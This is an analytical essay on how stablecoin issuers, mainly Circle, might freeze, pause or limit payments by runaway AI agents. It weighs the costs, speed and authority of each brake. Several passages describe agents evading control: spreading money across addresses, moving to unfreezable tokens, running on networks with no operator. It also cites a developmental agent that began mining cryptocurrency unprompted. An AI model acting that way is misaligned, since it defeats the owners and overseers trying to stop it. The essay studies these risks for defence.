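If the 2,000 agents pay only one another, choosing recipients at random, they still move $200 a second, or $444,000 in 37 minutes. That is more than four times the $100,000 they hold between them, but the group loses nothing because every payment goes to another member.

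Individual balances barely change either. In 37 minutes, each agent sends 4,440 payments and typically receives within 67 of that number. At five cents a payment, about two-thirds of the agents would end within $3.33 of their original $50.

The loop would cost facilitators money because they pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate these fees at about a quarter of a cent per payment on Base, so facilitators would spend roughly $10 a second, or $23,000 in 37 minutes. They would have a good reason to cut the agents off long before Circle did. If each payment also bought some computing work, the agents would waste that too.

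A freeze is more useful when a small share of the payments leaves the group. If one payment in twenty goes to an outsider, the group loses $10 a second and runs out of money in about two and three-quarter hours. A freeze after 37 minutes would save nearly $78,000.

An alarm that counts payments, like the one Tomašev and colleagues suggest, would give the same warning for the harmless loop and the eight-minute drain, since both run at 4,000 payments a second. The better measure is how much money leaves a group of linked agents. In the study by Ling and colleagues, 85 percent of payments on Base went to an address in the payer's own group, so high turnover with little loss may be common.

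### Reaching enough addresses

Circle would need 2,000 calls to freeze every agent, more than five times the number of addresses it froze on Ethereum and Tron from 2023 to 2025. It could probably bundle the calls into fewer transactions, but its staff would still need a reliable list of the agents' addresses.

With USDC, but not USDT, they could shorten the list by freezing the sellers instead. If all 2,000 agents buy from the same ten sellers, ten freezes would stop the payments, but the sellers' other customers could no longer pay them either.

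A partial freeze reduces losses in proportion to the number of wallets frozen. If Circle froze 1,800 of the agents' wallets, the loss would fall from $200 to $20 a second. With $50 in each wallet, the remaining 200 would still be empty in eight minutes, but the loss from them would total only $10,000.

Freezing the right address can still fail if the code has gaps. After thieves exploited the trading protocol Balancer in November 2025, operators of the Sonic network froze suspected thieves' addresses within two hours, but 78.5 percent of the funds escaped through a gap in the freeze function, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*. USDC's freeze function does not have this gap.

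### Switching to another asset

A faulty agent has no motive to avoid a freeze, but its instructions may lead it to avoid one anyway. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends that agents limit which stablecoins they accept and stop using any that shows signs of stress, even if it was acceptable before. This is sensible protection against a token losing its dollar price, but if Circle froze a few hundred agents, others following such a rule might treat the freezes as a sign of stress and sell their USDC.

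Agents trying to avoid a freeze could use a token that its issuer can't freeze. According to BlockSec, the basic version of USDe, a dollar token from the company Ethena, has no blacklist function. But BlockSec also finds that the tokens that are easiest to trade tend to be freezable.

Switching assets is harder for a shopping agent than for a thief. The seller has to accept the new asset, and the agent's wallet has to permit the exchange. An agent that can only make x402 payments in USDC will keep trying to pay in USDC. The Binance thieves gave up 12 percent to leave a freezable token, but nothing in an ordinary payment loop would make an agent do that.

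### Authority and a reason to act

No law would require Circle to stop a faulty agent that pays lawful sellers, though Circle's terms would let it. *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk* notes that the terms of Paxos, which issues the dollar token PYUSD, commit it to following lawful orders, but such an order would rarely come in time to stop a payment loop. The simplest source of authority is the owner's consent. If the software company's customers agreed in advance that it could ask Circle to freeze their agents' funds, few people could object to the freeze.

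Denton suggests that the authority could come from public bodies. A central bank could hold powers, prepared in advance, to cut off agents when financial stability was at risk, while a consumer regulator kept a register of the agents' wallets. The central bank's powers would not cover the example, because $100,000 is too small to threaten financial stability.

Circle has little direct reason to act, since it would take on the legal risk of a mistaken freeze to protect someone else's $100,000. But it has a commercial reason to look capable of acting. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports that Circle's Heath Tarbert told a congressional committee on 2 September 2026 that AI agents need programmable payment systems that operate around the clock. Lawmakers pressed Circle on how it would establish identity when software starts a payment. If Circle sells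 round-the-clock payments for agents, it will find it hard to argue that stopping them is someone else's job, especially after a large failure.

### A fault, a hijack and an agent that avoids being stopped

How well the six premises hold depends on what has gone wrong.

A freeze suits a software fault in most respects, because the agents stay at the same addresses, keep paying in the same token and have owners who want them stopped. But the issuer may not be able to act in time. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. The loss happened in a single transfer, so freezing the agent's own address could not have prevented it.

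A single fault can also defeat several safeguards at once. Airre and Lijour calculate that if five independent safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. Adding a 1 percent chance of a shared fault that disables all five raises the overall risk to about 1 percent. An issuer's freeze is slow, but it could be useful here because it does not depend on the software that runs the agents.

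A hijacked agent is closest to the cases that issuers already handle. If an attacker took over the 2,000 agents and directed their payments to one address, the agents would still run out of money in eight minutes, but the $100,000 would be at that address. Circle would also have clearer grounds for a freeze, since there had been a theft. A freeze after 37 minutes would catch only what the attacker had not yet moved or sold, and the Binance thieves exchanged $325 million in about 20 minutes.

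The argument is weakest for an agent that acts to avoid being stopped. Such an agent could hold little in freezable tokens and spread its money over many addresses before anyone noticed a problem. Marino and Juels cite a case in which Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining typically pays in a blockchain's native coin rather than a stablecoin. Some developers also run agents on decentralized networks, where there may be no operator who can switch them off.

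Denton answers that enforcement doesn't need to be perfect as long as it creates enough friction, because most economic activity still touches the regulated financial system. That seems right for an agent that needs to hire people or buy from ordinary companies, most of which want dollars. The argument is less convincing for an agent that buys computing power from sellers who accept cryptocurrency. Freezes would make that agent's purchases more expensive and limit its choice of sellers, but they probably wouldn't stop it.

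### Who may intervene, and how widely

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* classifies emergency powers by how much they stop, from a whole network down to one account, and by who can use them: a fixed group of key holders, an appointed council or a community that votes. In this classification, an issuer's freeze is a narrow power held by key holders. A token-wide pause is held by the same key holders but stops everyone who uses the token on that blockchain.

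The paper estimates the cost of having an emergency power this way:

```
expected cost = standing cost of the power
              + sum over possible incidents of:
                  probability × (time to contain × damage per minute + disruption)
```

The standing cost is the trust people lose because the power exists, even if nobody uses it. The paper suggests estimating disruption as the value of the payments a measure would stop in one minute, adjusted for how strongly the community objects. Without that adjustment, freezing the 2,000 agents would cost $12,000 in disruption, while pausing USDC on every blockchain would cost about $104 million to protect $100,000.

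These figures are rough. The formula overstates the disruption from a short pause, because the money is delayed rather than lost. The paper also counts disruption once, however long the measure lasts. That is hard to defend for a payment token, because a three-hour pause would make people miss more deadlines than a three-minute one.

To test the framework, the paper examines 52 interventions in detail, most of them responses to thefts and technical exploits:

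| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Appointed council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

In several of the five cases, someone had already stopped the loss and the vote decided what to do with the money, so the success figures do not show that votes work best. The response times start at detection, so even a typical response by key holders would come more than 20 minutes after the eight-minute drain had ended.

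In this small sample of very different incidents, narrow measures did at least as well as broad ones. Measures aimed at an account or a single feature had a median success of 25.8 percent and took 90 minutes, compared with 10.0 percent and 114 minutes for measures that stopped a whole application or network.

The paper favors appointed councils with limited mandates that they have to renew. A council would be too slow to act first against runaway agents, but it could review a freeze the next day. Neither Circle's nor Tether's freeze power currently comes with such a review.

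### Pausing the whole token

Circle wouldn't need a list of addresses for a token-wide pause. One instruction would stop all 2,000 agents on a blockchain from transferring the token, even from new addresses they opened there. The instruction would still have to arrive within eight minutes.

A pause would stop everyone else's payments too. Suppose Cora has borrowed 10,000 USDC from a lending pool against ether worth $15,000, and the pool may sell her collateral if its value falls below $12,500. During the pause, the price of ether drops by 20 percent, leaving her collateral worth $12,000. Cora has the USDC to repay the loan, but the transfer fails. She can add more ether if she has any. Otherwise, when the pause ends, someone may force a sale of her collateral before her repayment goes through.

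The pool could also lose money. Other traders normally repay a risky loan in exchange for the collateral, but they cannot do this while USDC is paused. If ether fell until the collateral was worth less than $10,000, the pool's depositors could be left with the shortfall. Lending services can sometimes stop forced sales and still accept repayments, but pausing the token blocks repayments too.

A rush of redemptions is the larger danger. Aronoff, Calabia and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* that many people may rush to redeem a stablecoin if they cannot move it, or fear that they won't be able to. A pause blocks redemptions too, so the rush would begin when the pause ended. Once its cash ran out, Circle would have to sell government securities to pay the redemptions, and those sales take a day to settle.

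Most holders could not join the redemption queue anyway. Aronoff and colleagues cite research finding that only 521 entities can redeem directly with Circle and only six with Tether. Everyone else has to sell on an exchange. Exchanges could keep trading USDC in their own records during a pause, but the traders who usually buy it below a dollar and redeem it for a dollar could not do so. Without them, the price could fall further.

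Two past incidents give a sense of how far a stablecoin's price might fall if its issuer paused it. In October 2025, Paxos accidentally created $300 trillion of PYUSD and erased it within 23 minutes. The lending service Aave paused its PYUSD activity, and the token briefly traded about 0.5 percent below a dollar. In March 2023, Circle could not reach $3.3 billion of its reserves at the failed Silicon Valley Bank, and USDC fell to $0.87. Neither incident was a deliberate pause by the issuer. If an issuer with healthy reserves clearly explained a pause, the price drop might be closer to PYUSD's.

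Even a 0.5 percent fall in the price of USDC would mean a paper loss of about $346 million on the late-November supply, more than six times the value of all the x402 payments that Hodge counted in over a year. Most holders would lose nothing if the price recovered, but those who had to sell that day would lose money. The damage could also spread to trading pools. Aronoff and colleagues counted more than $270 million in USDC in the pools of one exchange protocol, Uniswap, on Ethereum alone.

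A pause makes sense when the fault is in the token, for example if someone steals the key used to create USDC, because every holder is then already at risk. Faulty agents seem very unlikely to cause a loss large enough to justify a pause at today's scale.

### Brakes that act sooner

Most alternatives try to avoid the delay by setting the limit before anything goes wrong.

#### Temporary holds and rate limits

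Unlike today's freezes, a temporary hold would expire, for instance after 24 hours, unless the owner or a court confirmed it. Because a mistaken hold would do less harm, an issuer could act on weaker evidence and therefore sooner. It would still have to act within eight minutes to save any of the $100,000.

The token could delay some transfers automatically. Aronoff and colleagues suggest time locks for unusually large transfers between blockchains, which would give the issuer time to catch a mistake but would never apply to five-cent payments.

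A limit on total spending would work much better, and nobody would have to recognise the failure first. If the token contract let each of the 2,000 agents spend no more than $5 an hour, every agent would stop after 50 seconds and the group would lose $10,000 in the first hour.

But to enforce the limit, the contract would need to keep a running total for each address, which would make transfers more expensive. It would also need a way to exempt companies that make large payments, and people could get around the limit by splitting their money between addresses. If only Circle imposed the limit, developers could move their agents to another token. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) similarly argues that no single actor controls how separate agent markets are from the human economy, so any change takes coordination.

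Tomašev and colleagues also consider a small tax on each payment between agents. In the loop where agents pay only each other, a one-cent tax would take $40 a second and use up the $100,000 in about 42 minutes. That would stop the loop, but the money would be lost, whereas without the tax it would only have circulated among the agents. The tax works better as a deterrent for agents that take costs into account.

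#### Registered agent addresses

Denton proposes mandatory registration of wallets that agents control, and Tomašev and colleagues would tie each agent's cryptographic identity to a verified legal owner, including agents that other agents create. With a register, Circle could see which addresses belonged to the faulty software and whom to call. A register would also make spending limits practical, since they could apply only to registered agents.

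The most dangerous agents would not register, and their payments would look like anyone else's. Sellers could refuse unregistered payers, but then people would have to prove they were not agents. Registration would therefore help most with software faults and least with an agent that tries to avoid being stopped.

#### Reversible payments

If sellers had to wait an hour before spending what they received, a 37-minute response would be fast enough to recover the full $100,000. Marino and Juels list reversible transactions among the safeguards that researchers should study. But most of these sellers deliver immediately, so a seller that had already provided two million small services would bear the loss instead of the buyers, unless it also delayed delivery by an hour.

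Someone would also have to decide which payments to reverse. A Hoover Institution (2025) presentation warns that if AI companies become responsible for reversing agents' mistakes, strong centralized powers are likely to result. A market might spread that responsibility more widely. PYMNTS's *Getting Money Back Could Be Stablecoins’ Next Big Selling Point* (2026) expects banks and technology firms to sell recovery as a service. Such a service could suit a $500,000 invoice, but few people would pay for it to dispute a five-cent payment.

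#### Checks before payment

Singapore's central bank has proposed that financial firms check an agent's action before carrying it out. The bank worked with eight companies, including Circle, Visa and JPMorganChase, on the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it published on 3 July 2026. According to Bernama's *Singapore Unveils Safeguards Framework For AI Agents In Finance*, SAFR is a response to agents that work faster than people can practically oversee.

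PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* (2026) describes a system in which one component would confirm an agent's identity and what it may do, and another would store the rules that apply to it. An engine compares each proposed action with those rules, and a log records the decision. The action goes ahead, goes ahead with a flag for later review, waits for a person's approval, or fails.

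If SAFR paused any agent after it spent $5 in an hour, it would limit the loss to $10,000, the same as a limit in the token, without any change to USDC. The firm could also write different rules for different customers, which would be hard to do in a token contract. But human approval would have to be rare, because the 2,000 agents make 4,000 payments a second, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that a high volume of requests can make human checks infeasible. The system would have to request approval once per agent, or once for the whole group, and block everything else in the meantime.

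SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. SAFR also covers only payments that pass through a firm that has adopted it. An agent with its own key could submit a USDC transfer directly to the blockchain and avoid the check.

Some of those payments could be checked on the blockchain itself. See and Tan (2026), in *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails*, cite earlier work on attaching conditions to money and enforcing them on the blockchain. They argue that manual compliance would cancel much of the benefit of instant payments. A system of this kind already runs on the Linea network. According to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Linea's operator has been able since January 2026 to simulate each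 transaction and drop any that would break a rule registered by the application involved. So far, developers have used such rules to protect lending and trading applications from theft. An hourly limit on agents' payments would be a new use, and it would work only on networks whose operators agreed to enforce it.
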